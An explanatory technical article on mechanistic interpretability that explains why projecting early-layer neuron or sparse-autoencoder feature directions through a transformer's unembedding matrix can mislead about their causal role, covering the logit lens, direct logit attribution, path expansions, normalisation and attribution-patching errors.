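# When direct unembedding projections of early-layer directions mislead about their causal role

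## How a direction inside a model is turned into a list of words

A language model computes with vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and converts one of them into scores for words only at the end. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, often apply this last step earlier. They take a vector from inside the model, multiply it by the matrix that normally produces the word scores, and read the highest-scoring words. When the vector is a fixed part of the model, such as the one a single neuron writes, the operation is called a direct projection. It takes one multiplication and doesn't require running the model on any text, which largely explains its popularity.

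The multiplication skips the layers that come after the one the vector is taken from. This matters little for a vector from the last layer, which has almost nothing left to pass through before the model produces its scores. But a vector from the first layer has nearly the whole model ahead of it, and later layers can react to it, turn it into something else or cancel it. The word list leaves out these effects, so for an early layer it can include words that the vector barely affects and omit words that it does affect.

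### From text to logits

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) mentions that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. This is why the lists contain so many fragments. The model keeps one vector for each token position. The vector starts as a stored embedding of the token, and a stack of layers gradually changes it until the model can use it to predict the next token.

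*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream, computes something, and adds the result back; the stream itself does no processing. A layer can remove something from the stream only by adding its negative.

Every layer has an attention part and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) part. The attention part consists of several heads, which move information between positions. At each position, a head reads from the streams at that position and earlier ones, then adds the result to the stream at that position. The MLP part works on one position at a time. It consists of neurons, each with one vector that determines how strongly an input activates it and another that it adds to the stream in proportion to that activation. A component is any part of the model that writes to the stream,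 such as a head, a neuron, or a whole attention or MLP layer. GPT-2 small, an old and much-studied OpenAI model, has twelve layers, a stream of 768 numbers, and 3,072 neurons in each MLP layer.

Since every write is an addition, the vector at the end is a sum. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, write it out in full. For a model with n layers, at one position:

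hₙ = h₀ + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + … + aₙ + mₙ

Here h₀ is the embedding, and aₖ and mₖ are what the attention and MLP parts of layer k added. The formula is correct, but its terms are easy to mistake for independent contributions. The model computed a₂ from the sum of all the terms before it, so changing m₁ would change a₂ and probably every later term.

Two steps remain. The final normalisation rescales hₙ to a standard size and multiplies each of its entries by a learned gain. The unembedding matrix, U, then turns the result into one score per token in the vocabulary, called a logit:

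logits = U · norm(hₙ)

U has one row for each token, or 50,257 rows in GPT-2. A token's logit is the inner product of its row with the normalised vector, so it is large when the two point the same way. A standard formula then converts the logits into probabilities, with higher logits giving higher probabilities. Each row of U is a direction in the same space as the residual stream, so a vector from the middle of the model can be compared with words.

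### Features, and the vectors they write

Individual neurons make awkward objects of study, because many of them respond to several unrelated things. Much recent work uses features instead. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that researchers train to rebuild a model's internal vectors out of a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. In the notation of Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026), in *Query Lens*:

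h ≈ a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …, where aᵢ = f(kᵢ · h)

Each feature i has an encoder vector kᵢ, which detects the feature, and a decoder vector vᵢ. The inner product of kᵢ with h measures how well the current state matches the feature. The function f sets weak matches to zero, so nearly all the activations aᵢ are zero on any given token. The feature writes vᵢ scaled by aᵢ. For GPT-2 small, Lee and colleagues used a dictionary of about 32,000 features, roughly forty times the number of dimensions in the stream.

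A sparse autoencoder sits outside the model and describes vectors that the model has already produced, so its features don't strictly write anything. A transcoder's features come closer to doing so. The transcoder is trained to predict an MLP layer's output from that layer's input, so its features can stand in for the layer's computation. In both cases the formula is only approximate, and Barez and colleagues warn that many extracted features may play no causal part in the model. But the decoder vector is the same for every prompt, and people want to know what it stands for.

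### One multiplication, three uses

Researchers apply the unembedding matrix to whole intermediate states, to fixed directions, and to the output of one component on one prompt. They often call all three "logit lens", even though they use them to answer different questions.

The logit lens proper takes the whole residual stream after some layer k and treats it as if it were the final one:

U · norm(hₖ)

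The logit lens shows what the model would predict at a given position if all the remaining layers added nothing. A pseudonymous blogger, nostalgebraist, introduced it in 2020 and tried it on GPT-2, including the largest version, which has 48 layers. nostalgebraist displayed the results as grids, with a column for each token, a row for each layer, and the top guess in each cell. Often the model had a decent guess by the middle layers, and the later layers refined it. After "model with 175", for example, intermediate layers favoured "million", the final output was a comma, and the true continuation was "billion".

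The same post reported that the lens's guesses at early layers were sometimes simple and sensible, and about as often nonsense. They also didn't resemble the input token, though one might expect it to still be visible that early. Nostalgebraist pointed out that one could build a model that performs exactly the same computation as GPT-2 but rotates its vectors at every layer, and the lens would then return gibberish. The lens works to the extent that a layer keeps its information in the format the output step uses. Training encourages this, since each layer only adds to what is already there, but nothing guarantees it at any layer.

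A direct projection replaces the state with a fixed direction v, such as a neuron's output vector or a feature's decoder vector:

U · v

The projection shows which tokens the direction would favour if it reached the end of the model unaltered. Lee and colleagues trace this use to work from 2021 and 2022 on MLP weights; researchers later applied it to sparse autoencoder features. For example, suppose the stream has two dimensions and the vocabulary has three tokens, with rows (1, 0) for "film", (0, 1) for "the" and (0.6, 0.8) for "theless". The direction (1, 2) scores 1 for "film", 2 for "the" and 2.2 for "theless", so its token list, from highest score to lowest, is "theless", "the", "film".

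If the feature fires three times as strongly, all the scores triple and their order stays the same, so one list can serve for every prompt. The order reverses when the activation is negative. Sparse autoencoder features normally have no negative activations, but neurons do. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) found that in models with gated MLP layers, a common modern design, nearly half the components carrying a prediction had negative activations, so a list read without the sign gives the wrong tokens. The size of the scores also means little, because without a prompt there is no final vector to normalise and no way to know whether a score of 2.2 is large.

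Direct logit attribution, or DLA, puts the prompt back. It takes the vector w that one component wrote on one particular run, at the position where the prediction happens, and computes that component's share of the logit of a token t:

share of t's logit = (uₜ · w) / s

In this formula, uₜ is the token's row of U, adjusted for the final normalisation's learned gain, and s is the factor by which the normalisation divided the final vector on that run. Some versions omit the normalisation, including the one in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026), which also splits each attention head's share by the position the head read from. Oskin includes the normalisation, so the shares of all the components and the embeddings add up exactly to the logit.

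DLA measures how much of a token's score came from the vector w that a component wrote, given the final vector the model produced. At the coarsest level, it divides the score in a twelve-layer model into twenty-five contributions, two for each layer and one for the embedding. For a neuron or a feature, w is a fixed direction times its activation, so DLA and the direct projection rank tokens in the same order whenever the activation is positive. An attention head has no single fixed output, so listing the words for what it wrote requires a prompt.

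Across eighteen models, Oskin found that the contributions against the predicted token totalled a median of seven times the net contribution in its favour. A large contribution from one component may therefore mean very little until we know how much of it the others cancel. Oskin also compared reading a neuron's output vector on its own with measuring what the neuron contributes in use, which depends about equally on the vector and on when the neuron fires. The vector alone narrowed the answer to a seventh of the vocabulary, which in GPT-2 would still leave about 7,000 tokens.

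All these uses apply the unembedding matrix to an internal vector and skip whatever later components do. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) points out that DLA therefore assumes a direction, once written, stays in the residual stream to the end. DLA's contributions do at least sum exactly to the logits, and a logit lens reading from the second-last layer skips little computation. The direct projection of a layer-1 direction is not part of such a sum, and it skips much more of the model.

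### What it means for a component to have a causal role

Claims about what a component "does" are causal claims, usually made precise by imagining an intervention. A component's causal role is how the output would change if its write were different, for example removed, doubled, or replaced with its write from another prompt. None of the three calculations intervenes on the model. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library that adapts DLA to models that score answers, accordingly describes attribution as purely observational. Barez and colleagues similarly say that the tokens decoded by the logit lens are at most information recoverable from the state, which the model may or may not use.

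Lincroft and colleagues ran a model on a prompt about the Eiffel Tower and applied the logit lens to the state at "Tower" after layer 20. The top token was "France", with "Paris" third. They then copied that state into the same layer of a run on "The Colosseum is in the city of", and the model's answer changed from "Rome" to "Paris". The logit lens gave related words but ranked the wrong one first, and only the intervention showed that the state could change the model's answer.

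The total effect of a component is the change in the model's output when you change the component and recompute everything after it. The direct effect is the part that reaches the output through only the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix, bypassing all later attention and MLP layers. The indirect effect is the part that arises because what the component adds to the residual stream changes the outputs of those later layers. A direct projection concerns only the direct effect.

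Some components affect the model's output mainly through later components rather than directly. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026), which translates small transformers into readable programs, describes an MLP layer that matters because a later attention head uses its output. To find the words the layer promotes, one must multiply its output by that head's own matrix and then by the unembedding matrix. Applying the unembedding matrix alone shows only a side effect, and the paper calls the resulting interpretations "illusory". It adds that many components work by influencing which tokens a later head attends to, and this influence need not correspond to any list of promoted words.

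The stream at each position directly feeds only the prediction for that position. Whatever a component writes at an earlier word therefore has no direct effect on the final prediction, even if its token list looks relevant. It can affect that prediction only if a later attention head carries it to the end of the sentence.

Lee and colleagues open their paper with feature 17000 in layer 1. Its direct projection puts "anwhile", "aping", "unle", "theless" and "pie" near the top. They label this list uninterpretable, though two of the tokens look like the ends of "meanwhile" and "nonetheless", and a determined reader might see a feature for linking words. When they add an estimate of how the later layers respond to the same vector, the top tokens become "Everest", "summit", "GoPro", "Leica" and "film", which they summarise as travel documentary filmmaking. Both lists use the same decoder vector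 and unembedding matrix. The second is much easier to make sense of, but that alone does not make it right. One way to test the lists is to turn the feature up while the model is writing and see whether "theless", "Everest" or neither becomes more likely.

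## What the projection leaves out

Turning a feature up slightly adds a little more of its vector, v, to the residual stream. The direct projection shows how v itself changes the logits, but it leaves out the changes that arise because every later layer receives a slightly different input. For small changes, a short derivation gives a formula for everything the projection omits.

### The responses of later layers

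Call each attention layer and each MLP layer a block. If the stream before a block is h, the stream after it is h + R(h), where R(h) is what the block writes. Now add a small vector d to h. The block's output changes by approximately J·d, where J is the block's Jacobian, a matrix that records how much each number in the output changes per unit change in each number of the input. The stream after the block therefore changes by

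d + J·d = (I + J)·d

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector as it is. The next block transforms this new change by the same rule. Lee and colleagues repeat the step for every block between the feature and the output. If m blocks follow the layer that writes v, the change in the logits per unit of extra activation is

Δlogits ≈ U · (I + Jₘ) · … · (I + J₂) · (I + J₁) · v

This version omits normalisation, which needs separate treatment. With two later blocks, multiplying out the brackets gives four terms:

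U·v + U·J₁·v + U·J₂·v + U·J₂·J₁·v

The first term is the direct projection. The next two are what each block adds in response to v itself, and the last is what the second block adds in response to the first block's response. Each term corresponds to a path through the model that passes through some blocks and bypasses the others. Keeping only U·v is equivalent to setting every Jacobian to zero, which assumes that no later block responds to v.

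Each additional block doubles the number of terms. In GPT-2 small, 22 blocks follow the first layer, so the expansion for a direction from that layer has 2²² terms, or 4,194,304, and the direct projection is one of them. It is one of four terms for a direction from the eleventh layer and the only term for a direction from the last layer. Counting each of the twelve heads in an attention layer as a separate route raises the first-layer figure to 26¹¹, or about 3.7 quadrillion. Nobody inspects these terms one by one, but path patching, which lets a change through only along chosen routes, can measure groups of them.

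Many of the omitted terms may be small. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, counted paths in this way for image-recognition networks and measured how much gradient travelled along them. The gradient is built from the same Jacobians as the formula above. In a network with 54 blocks, the average path passes through 27, but the gradient along a path shrank roughly exponentially with the number of blocks on it, and paths through more than about twenty blocks contributed almost nothing. If language models behave similarly, most of what a direct projection misses lies in the shorter paths. There are still many of these after GPT-2 small's first layer, with 22 through a single block and 231 through two. Lee and colleagues also found that including the later layers' responses gave a larger relative improvement over direct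 projection for features further from the output.

The omitted terms vary with the prompt, unlike the direct term. A block's response to v depends on the rest of the stream, since a neuron inactive on one prompt may be active on another. To get one list from the full formula, researchers have to pick a reference prompt or average the Jacobians over many prompts, as *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) does.

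### An example with three tokens

A small model shows how far the direct projection and the total effect can diverge. Its vocabulary is A, B and C, and its unembedding matrix U is the identity, so the three numbers in the final vector are the logits of A, B and C. An early component writes v = (1, 0.2, 0). One later block then writes (−0.9, 0, 2) for every unit in the first coordinate. The rest of the stream is zero, and there is no normalisation.

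The direct projection is U·v = (1, 0.2, 0). It puts A first, B second and C last, with a score of zero.

The first coordinate of v is 1, so the later block writes (−0.9, 0, 2). The total effect is

(1, 0.2, 0) + (−0.9, 0, 2) = (0.1, 0.2, 2)

C now comes first and A last, the reverse of the direct list. The later block erases nine tenths of what the component wrote towards A. Janiak and colleagues documented a real case of such erasure. The block also uses the same coordinate as its cue for C. The cue doesn't have to point towards C in the unembedding matrix, because the block detects it with its own weights.

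Real models also have direct terms that favor a different token from the one the model predicts. In an example on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, a one-layer model completing the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" correctly predicts "E" after the token "IN". The direct path from "IN" to the logits has its largest weight on "utions", so the rest of the model has to outweigh that term.

Elhage and colleagues give a reason to expect such mismatches. The direct path from a token's embedding can only represent which tokens tend to follow that token, as "Obama" follows "Barack". Other parts of the model also learn some of these regularities, so training fits the direct path to whatever they miss. Its weights are therefore partly a correction to the rest of the model, and reading them alone can mislead. The same reasoning seems to apply to any early direction, since training adjusts the whole sum and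 doesn't require any single term to be meaningful by itself.

### Why the shares add up and the ablation effects don't

In the three-token model, a component's share under direct logit attribution (DLA) also differs from its ablation effect, which is how much the logits fall when the component is removed and the model is rerun. People often quote either number as the component's "contribution".

| | A | B | C |
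|---|---|---|---|
| DLA share of the early component | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| DLA share of the later block | −0.9 | 0 | 2 |
| **Sum of the shares** | **0.1** | **0.2** | **2** |
| Fall when the early component is removed | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Fall when the later block is removed | −0.9 | 0 | 2 |
| **Sum of the falls** | **−0.8** | **0.2** | **4** |
| Actual logits | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2 |

The DLA shares add up to the logits, but they don't predict the effect of removing a component. The early component's share of C's logit is zero, yet removing it also removes the signal that the later block responds to, so C loses both its points.

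Each ablation effect is a correct answer to that counterfactual question, but the effects don't sum to C's logit. Removing either component lowers the logit by 2, so the effects total 4, although the logit is only 2 to begin with. If a is the early component's strength and b is the later block's, each 1 when present and 0 when removed, then C's logit is 2·a·b. Setting either factor to zero removes the full 2, and setting both to zero removes no more.

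Splitting the 2 points between the two components, say one each, would make their contributions add up to the total again. But the rule for splitting them would be a convention, because no experiment on this model could show that the early component was responsible for exactly one point.

In larger models, many paths pass through several components. Each block lies on half of all the paths, and any two blocks share a quarter of them, so ablating each of the two separately removes that quarter both times. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) notes that changing several components together adds cross terms, one for each pair at second order. These terms don't affect a ranking of components tested one at a time, but they do affect any claim about a group, such as "these five heads account for 80% of the behaviour".

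For the later block in the table, the DLA share and the ablation effect are identical because no block comes after it. Ignoring normalisation, the same is true of any component of the last block. The two measures differ only when ablating a component changes the output of later blocks, so a large DLA share is fairly good evidence about the causal role of a late component and much weaker evidence about that of an early one. A share near zero is almost no evidence about an early component's role.

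### Writes at earlier tokens

So far v and the logits have belonged to the same token position. We can include writes at earlier positions in the formula by joining the streams of all positions into one long vector. Only an attention layer's Jacobian, not the identity matrix or an MLP layer's Jacobian, has entries that link one position to another. In these models, those entries run only from earlier positions to later ones.

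Only attention moves information between token positions, so a feature written at an earlier token has no direct effect on the final prediction. Of the 4,194,304 paths through the layers after the first in GPT-2 small, 2,048 skip every attention layer. These paths, which include the direct path, contribute exactly zero to the logits at the last token. The direct path affects only the prediction at the feature's own position, which is for a token already in the prompt.

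If the early component in the three-token example is at an earlier word, and the later block is an attention head that carries its response to the last position, the effect at the last position is only (−0.9, 0, 2). The component now only lowers A's logit, even though A ranks first in the component's projection.

When an early write changes where a later head attends, the head moves different information, which may come from other components. Elhage and colleagues found a clear example in two-layer models without MLPs. A first-layer head attends mostly to the previous token and records that token at each position. Second-layer "induction heads" use this record to continue repeated text. Suppose a tokeniser splits "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley", and the name has already appeared once. When the model reaches "D" again, an induction head attends to the earlier "urs", because the previous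 token recorded there is "D", and raises the logit of "urs".

The first-layer head writes information about "D" at "urs", but the effect on the final prediction is to favour "urs". The head's direct projection could have produced a sensible list of words associated with "D" without revealing this effect. Elhage and colleagues warn that anyone who overlooked the connection between the heads would entirely misunderstand what the first-layer head is for.

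### Normalisation

The final normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, s, and applies a learned gain and bias. Elhage and colleagues point out that every step except the division is fixed and can be merged into the neighbouring weights. The division is harder because s depends on the whole final vector, and therefore on every component that contributes to it.

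Researchers usually freeze s by recording its value on the original run and treating it as a constant, which allows DLA shares to add up. Dividing all of a component's scores by the same number doesn't change their order. But removing a component changes s, which rescales every other component's contribution, and freezing s leaves out this effect.

In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured the error in direct logit attribution (DLA) for the attention heads of GPT-2 small on 1,000 passages of text. They compared DLA with the true direct effect, which they obtained by subtracting a head's output from the final vector and recalculating the normalisation. The average difference was 49% of the true effect's average size, with a confidence interval from 30% to 66%. When they fine-tuned the model to work without normalisation, the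 difference was zero. So in the ordinary model, DLA is a rough estimate even of the direct effect, which excludes any effect through later layers.

For a small change, the missing part has a simple form. Let x be the final vector after subtraction of the mean, with the gain merged into U and the bias ignored. Adding a little of v to x changes the logits, per unit, by

U·v / s − (x·v / |x|²) · logits

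Freezing s keeps the first term and drops the second. The second term is a multiple of the current logits, so it scales them all by the same factor. It can be substantial even when U·v is zero.

Some neurons appear to work almost entirely this way. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) studies "entropy neurons" in the final MLP layer, whose output vectors are unusually large but have almost no effect on the logits when projected. In GPT-2 small, the unembedding matrix maps about a dozen of the stream's 768 dimensions to nearly zero, and these neurons write almost exclusively into those dimensions. This makes the final vector longer, so s increases and all the logits shrink.

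For example, suppose three tokens have logits of 4, 2 and 0, which gives the first a probability of 87%. If an entropy neuron doubles s, the logits become 2, 1 and 0, and its probability falls to 67%. The ranking is the same, but the model is less confident. A direct projection of this neuron would still return a list of top tokens, since some token always scores highest, but the list would be close to noise.

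To test the mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues fixed each neuron's activation at its average value and measured how much the model's loss (its prediction error) changed, once with s recalculated and once with s frozen. The two measurements did not differ significantly for 100 randomly chosen neurons. They differed a lot for six entropy neurons, and in some cases freezing s removed most of the effect. Baroni and colleagues later found independently that ablating the three strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 medium raised the loss in the original model but did not change it in the version without normalisation.

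These neurons are in the last layer, so no later attention or MLP layer mediates their effect. By the usual definition that effect is entirely direct, yet the direct projection misses it. GPT-2 small also normalises the input to each block after an early component, so a large early write can weaken everything else those blocks receive. Stolfo and colleagues studied only the final layer, so their results don't establish how much early components affect the output this way.

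### Where the first-order formula fails

The product of Jacobians describes very small changes, so the full formula can also be wrong when a feature is removed or turned up tenfold. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) show in *Decomposing LLM Computation with Jets* that the sum over paths would be exact for changes of any size if every block were linear. Real blocks aren't linear, and the paper's more general expansion of a real model into paths leaves a remainder that belongs to no path. The paper adds that earlier work on paths often ignored or simplified the nonlinear parts.

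Thresholds are the simplest source of trouble. Suppose the later block in the three-token example writes nothing until the first coordinate exceeds 0.5, and then writes (−1.8, 0, 4) for each unit above 0.5. At an activation of 1 the block still writes (−0.9, 0, 2), and the logits are still (0.1, 0.2, 2). But the first-order effect now depends on the activation at which it is calculated. At 0.1 the block writes nothing and its Jacobian is zero, so the formula agrees with the direct projection that the component promotes A. At 1 the formula gives (−0.8, 0.2, 4) per unit. It therefore predicts that removing the component would lower C's logit by 4, when the actual drop is 2, though its prediction for doubling the activation is exactly right.

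Researchers can measure such errors because they use the same approximation as a shortcut for activation patching, which replaces one activation with its value from another prompt and reruns the model. The shortcut, attribution patching, estimates the result without the rerun by multiplying the change in the activation by the gradient of the output. Zhang and Wang compared the two methods on the five components with the largest true effects in each of fourteen combinations of model and task. The average error, as a share of the range of true effects, ranged from 7% for a number-comparison task in Gemma-2-2B to 69% for factual recall in Pythia-410M.

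One of the underestimated components was an attention head in layer 4 of GPT-2 small that detects repeated tokens. It ranked seventh by its true effect but 27th by its estimated effect, which was too small by a factor of 4.4.

Most of the error came from the network after the patched component. For MLP neurons, Zhang and Wang compared the curvature of the neuron's own activation function with the curvature of the whole path to the output. The path's curvature was 2 to 66 times larger, and the two were almost uncorrelated. This suggests that early components should be especially hard to approximate, since more of the network follows them. In Pythia-410M, however, the least reliable estimates were concentrated in the middle layers involved in the task.

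Adding the second-order term usually helped. On a task where the model must choose the correct one of two names, it reduced the error from 20% to 8% in Llama-3.1-8B. But it raised the error from 22% to 47% in Pythia-410M, because the changes there were too large for even the second-order formula.

It is hard to predict how accurate the approximation will be. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) applied both kinds of patching to two models that control robots. The estimates correlated with the true effects at 0.946 in one model and 0.089 in the other. Baroni and colleagues found that attribution patching was no more accurate in their version of GPT-2 small without normalisation, even though normalisation is an obvious possible cause of the error. The remaining nonlinear parts are the neurons' activation functions and the attention weights.

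Attention weights come from a softmax, which exponentiates a score for each earlier token and divides by the total. If a head gives a token a weight of 0.001, raising that token's score by 6.9 multiplies its exponential by about 1,000 and brings its weight to roughly 0.5. But the slope at the starting point is only about 0.001 per unit of score, so the first-order estimate of the increase is 0.007. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) gives the general rule that a small weight α becomes large only after the score has changed by about log(1/α).

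Changes this large don't occur in every experiment. When *Whose Effect Is It?* replaced whole states with states from another prompt, 90% of the effect remained with the attention weights held fixed. Interventions along directions trained for the purpose depended much more on changes in those weights. Turning up a single feature strongly enough may redirect an attention head in a way that ordinary text would not.

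The slope is just as small when a head already gives a token nearly all its attention. *AtP* (2024) identifies this saturation as a cause of false negatives, in which attribution patching misses components that matter. It reduces them by recalculating the softmax exactly and approximating only the steps after it. Elhage and colleagues describe this effect in induction heads. Once an induction head attends almost entirely to one position, a slight change to the first-layer head's record at that position barely changes its attention. A first-order estimate then assigns the first-layer head almost no importance, even though the induction head needs that record to find the position.

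## Whether a token list describes a feature's input or its output

A token list full of fragments such as "theless" is a sign that something may be wrong, but a feature can also have a tidy list and do little to promote the words on it. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) give an example from layer 8 of Gemma-2, an open Google model, where a feature's top five tokens by direct projection are all spellings of "primary". They turned the feature up while the model continued the phrase "She saw a". A moderate increase produced a sentence about a teacher, which they label as no effect. A large increase made the model repeat "school", with an occasional "primary".

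The feature fires on the word "primary", but turning it up mainly promotes "school" in the output. This seems to happen because the later layers are put in the state they would be in just after "primary", so they predict the word that usually follows. The token list describes the feature's input rather than its main effect on the output.

### Why early lists tend to name the current word

Because the residual stream starts as the current token's embedding, early features largely represent which token the model has just read. Many models also save memory by using one matrix both for these embeddings and for the unembedding. GPT-2 does this, as do the Gemma-2 models. In such a model, the embedding of a word w, written e_w, is the same vector as w's row in the unembedding matrix. Suppose an early feature detects w and writes a vector v close to e_w. Ignoring normalisation, its direct projection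 gives each token t the score

uₜ · v ≈ eₜ · e_w

If an early-layer feature's direction is the embedding of a word w, and the model uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, the projection scores each token t by the similarity between the embeddings of t and w. The word itself therefore usually comes first in the list, followed by its capitalised forms, inflections and translations. A last-layer feature that promotes w could write the same vector and would then have the same list.

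A feature in layer 8 of GPT-2 small fires on girls' names, but its token list also consists largely of girls' names, which makes it look like a feature that predicts them. It fires especially strongly on the second piece of a name that the tokeniser has split, such as "ole" in "Carole", but doesn't fire on "ole" without "Car" before it.

Models with separate embedding and unembedding matrices can show the same pattern if a word's two vectors are similar. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) projected features through each matrix and tested how often the resulting descriptions identified text that activates the feature. In Llama-3.1 8B, which has separate matrices, the success rates were 14% with the unembedding matrix and 12% with the embedding matrix. The difference between the matrices was small, though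 neither was very informative.

### How researchers came to read weights as words

The practice began with MLP neurons. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, projected neurons' output vectors onto the vocabulary in GPT-2 small and in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. They sampled ten vectors per layer and had graduate students look for patterns in each vector's top 30 tokens. One GPT-2 list included "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda". Depending on the layer, the students matched 20% to 65% of GPT-2's top tokens to a concept, and 40% to 70% of the other model's. Earlier work had described such patterns in the upper layers, but here they seemed to appear in every layer.

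Geva and colleagues concluded that the vectors promote these concepts, but for the early layers the annotations showed only that the token lists were readable. The formula behind their conclusion applies the output matrix to the residual stream at each layer, so it describes the effect on a logit lens reading at that layer.

*Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (Dar, Geva and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to all the attention and MLP weights, mostly in the 24-layer GPT-2 medium. It used the same matrix to project both the vectors that neurons use to detect their inputs and the vectors that neurons write. On average in each layer, the token lists for the most active vectors overlapped more with the logit lens reading of that layer's state than with the reading of a random state. But this compares two projections, and neither measures what the model goes on to output.

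They also found that the detecting and writing vectors shared at least 15% of their top 100 tokens in only about 5% of neurons, so the token list for a neuron's output vector is usually not just a list of what the neuron detects. The risk of mistaking an input for an output is probably greater for features from autoencoders trained on the residual stream, because those features are meant to describe what is already in the stream.

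They also fine-tuned GPT-2 small to classify film reviews and projected the changes in its weights. The changes to weights that read from the residual stream gave words such as "masterpiece" and "incompetence", but the changes to weights that write to it did not. The fine-tuned model only had to classify reviews, so promoting such words would have been of little use.

By 2024 researchers were projecting the decoder vectors of sparse autoencoder features too. In layer 8 of GPT-2 small they found features that favour verbs ending in "-ing", closing brackets or words in capitals. Public feature browsers such as Neuronpedia now show each feature's token list next to the texts that activate it.

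### Input scores and output scores

Arad and colleagues devised two scores that compare a feature's top 20 projected tokens with what activates the feature and with what it does. For the input score, they took at least twenty texts that strongly activate the feature and noted the token with the highest activation in each:

input score = share of these tokens that appear on the feature's list

The output score requires running the model. Arad and colleagues gave it the neutral prompt "In my experience," and raised the feature by ten times the largest feature activation they had recorded at that layer. They then found the listed token that the model ranked highest. If that token has rank r and probability p, and the vocabulary has V tokens, the run is worth

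(1 − r/V) · p

The output score is this value minus its value without the intervention. Gemma-2's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so the bracket is almost exactly 1 for any token with a substantial probability, and the output score is close to the increase in probability of the most favoured token on the list. Because the change passes through every later layer, the score reflects the total effect.

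The "primary" feature has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. A layer-22 feature whose token list consists of forms of "hair" has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. When Arad and colleagues amplified this feature by a suitable amount, the model wrote about a girl with messy hair in a crowd.

Input and output scores were computed for 100 random features in each layer of Gemma-2 2B and 9B, 6,800 features in all. In the first half of the layers, features tended to have high input scores and near-zero output scores. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Features in between tended to score low on both, so their token lists described neither what activated them nor what they promoted.

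Many of these early-layer projections were readable, though early projections have a reputation for being gibberish. In layer 0, one feature with "she", "It" and "we" on its list fires on pronouns such as "He" and "She". Another, with tokens beginning with "in" on its list, fires on the "in" at the end of "elastin". A layer-1 feature with various forms of "delta" on its list fires on the Greek letter in formulas.

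These results cover only residual-stream features from one family of models, which uses the same matrix for input and output. In models with separate matrices, fewer early-layer token lists might describe the input. The output score also depends on one prompt, one very large intervention and the single best token on the list. A score near zero shows that the feature didn't promote the listed words on that prompt, but it may have promoted others, as the "primary" feature did with "school".

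Some features score highly on both measures, and their output scores need careful interpretation. One feature in layer 3 lists "have", "has" and "had", along with Dutch, Italian and Greek equivalents, and fires on such words. Its list also contains "been", so when turning the feature up produced "I believe the answer been found so far", that counted as promoting a listed word. Similarly, a layer-18 feature with "contact" at the top of its list and "lenses" further down made the model write "lenses" repeatedly. Arad and colleagues found that features with an input score of at least 0.1 tended to produce words that often occur with their top listed token. A high output score can therefore arise in the same way as the "school" effect, if the usual next word happens to be on the list.

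### Testing descriptions based on the lists

Gur-Arieh and colleagues asked a related question about written descriptions of features. They gave a language model one of three kinds of evidence about a feature and had it write a description:

- the top and bottom 50 tokens of the feature's direct projection
- the tokens whose logits rose or fell most when they turned the feature up on 32 random passages
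- texts that strongly activate the feature, which is the usual method

Each description went through two tests. In the input test, another language model used the description to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. The description passed if the first five activated the feature more on average than the other five. In the output test, a judge model read three sets of generated text and picked the one that best matched the description. One set came from amplifying the described feature and the other two from amplifying random features, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

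These tests covered about 12,000 features and neurons from Gemma-2 2B, two versions of Llama-3.1 8B and GPT-2 small. Descriptions based on activating texts generally did better on the input test, while those based on direct projection or measured logit changes generally did better on the output test. The pattern was weaker in GPT-2 small. For its residual-stream features, the success rates on the output test were 42.8% for direct projection, 43.4% for measured logit changes and 44.1% for activating texts.

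Direct projection did worse on the output test in early layers and gradually improved with depth. This agrees with the results of Arad and colleagues, who used a different test on a narrower range of models. An average over all layers therefore makes direct projection look more reliable than it is for early features.

Even a list that correctly describes a feature's output may leave out what activates the feature. One feature activates on text about business and finance, but its output relates to war. Together, the two descriptions suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared input and output descriptions for 100 features and judged them similar in 41 cases. They found that the descriptions covered different aspects of the feature in 23 cases, that the projected tokens expressed a broader idea than the activating texts in another 23, and that the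 two had no clear relation in 13. They chose only features whose descriptions had passed both tests, so these figures don't show how often a list misleads.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues' work on "dead" features, which no text in the reference dataset had activated, gives more direct evidence that token lists can describe inputs. They sampled 1,850 of these features from Gemma-2 2B and built prompts from the tokens identified by direct projection and measured logit changes. The prompts activated 62% of the residual-stream features but only 9% of the MLP features. In 73% of the successes, one token from these lists was enough when placed after the marker that opens every text. The test was lenient, because they tried up to 1,600 prompts per feature and needed only one to work. Still, the gap between the two kinds of feature is consistent with residual-stream lists being more likely to describe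 inputs.

### Choosing features for steering

The distinction matters for steering, where people turn up a feature to make a model write about a topic. They usually choose the feature by looking at the texts that activate it. This can select a feature that activates on the topic but does little to make the model write about it.

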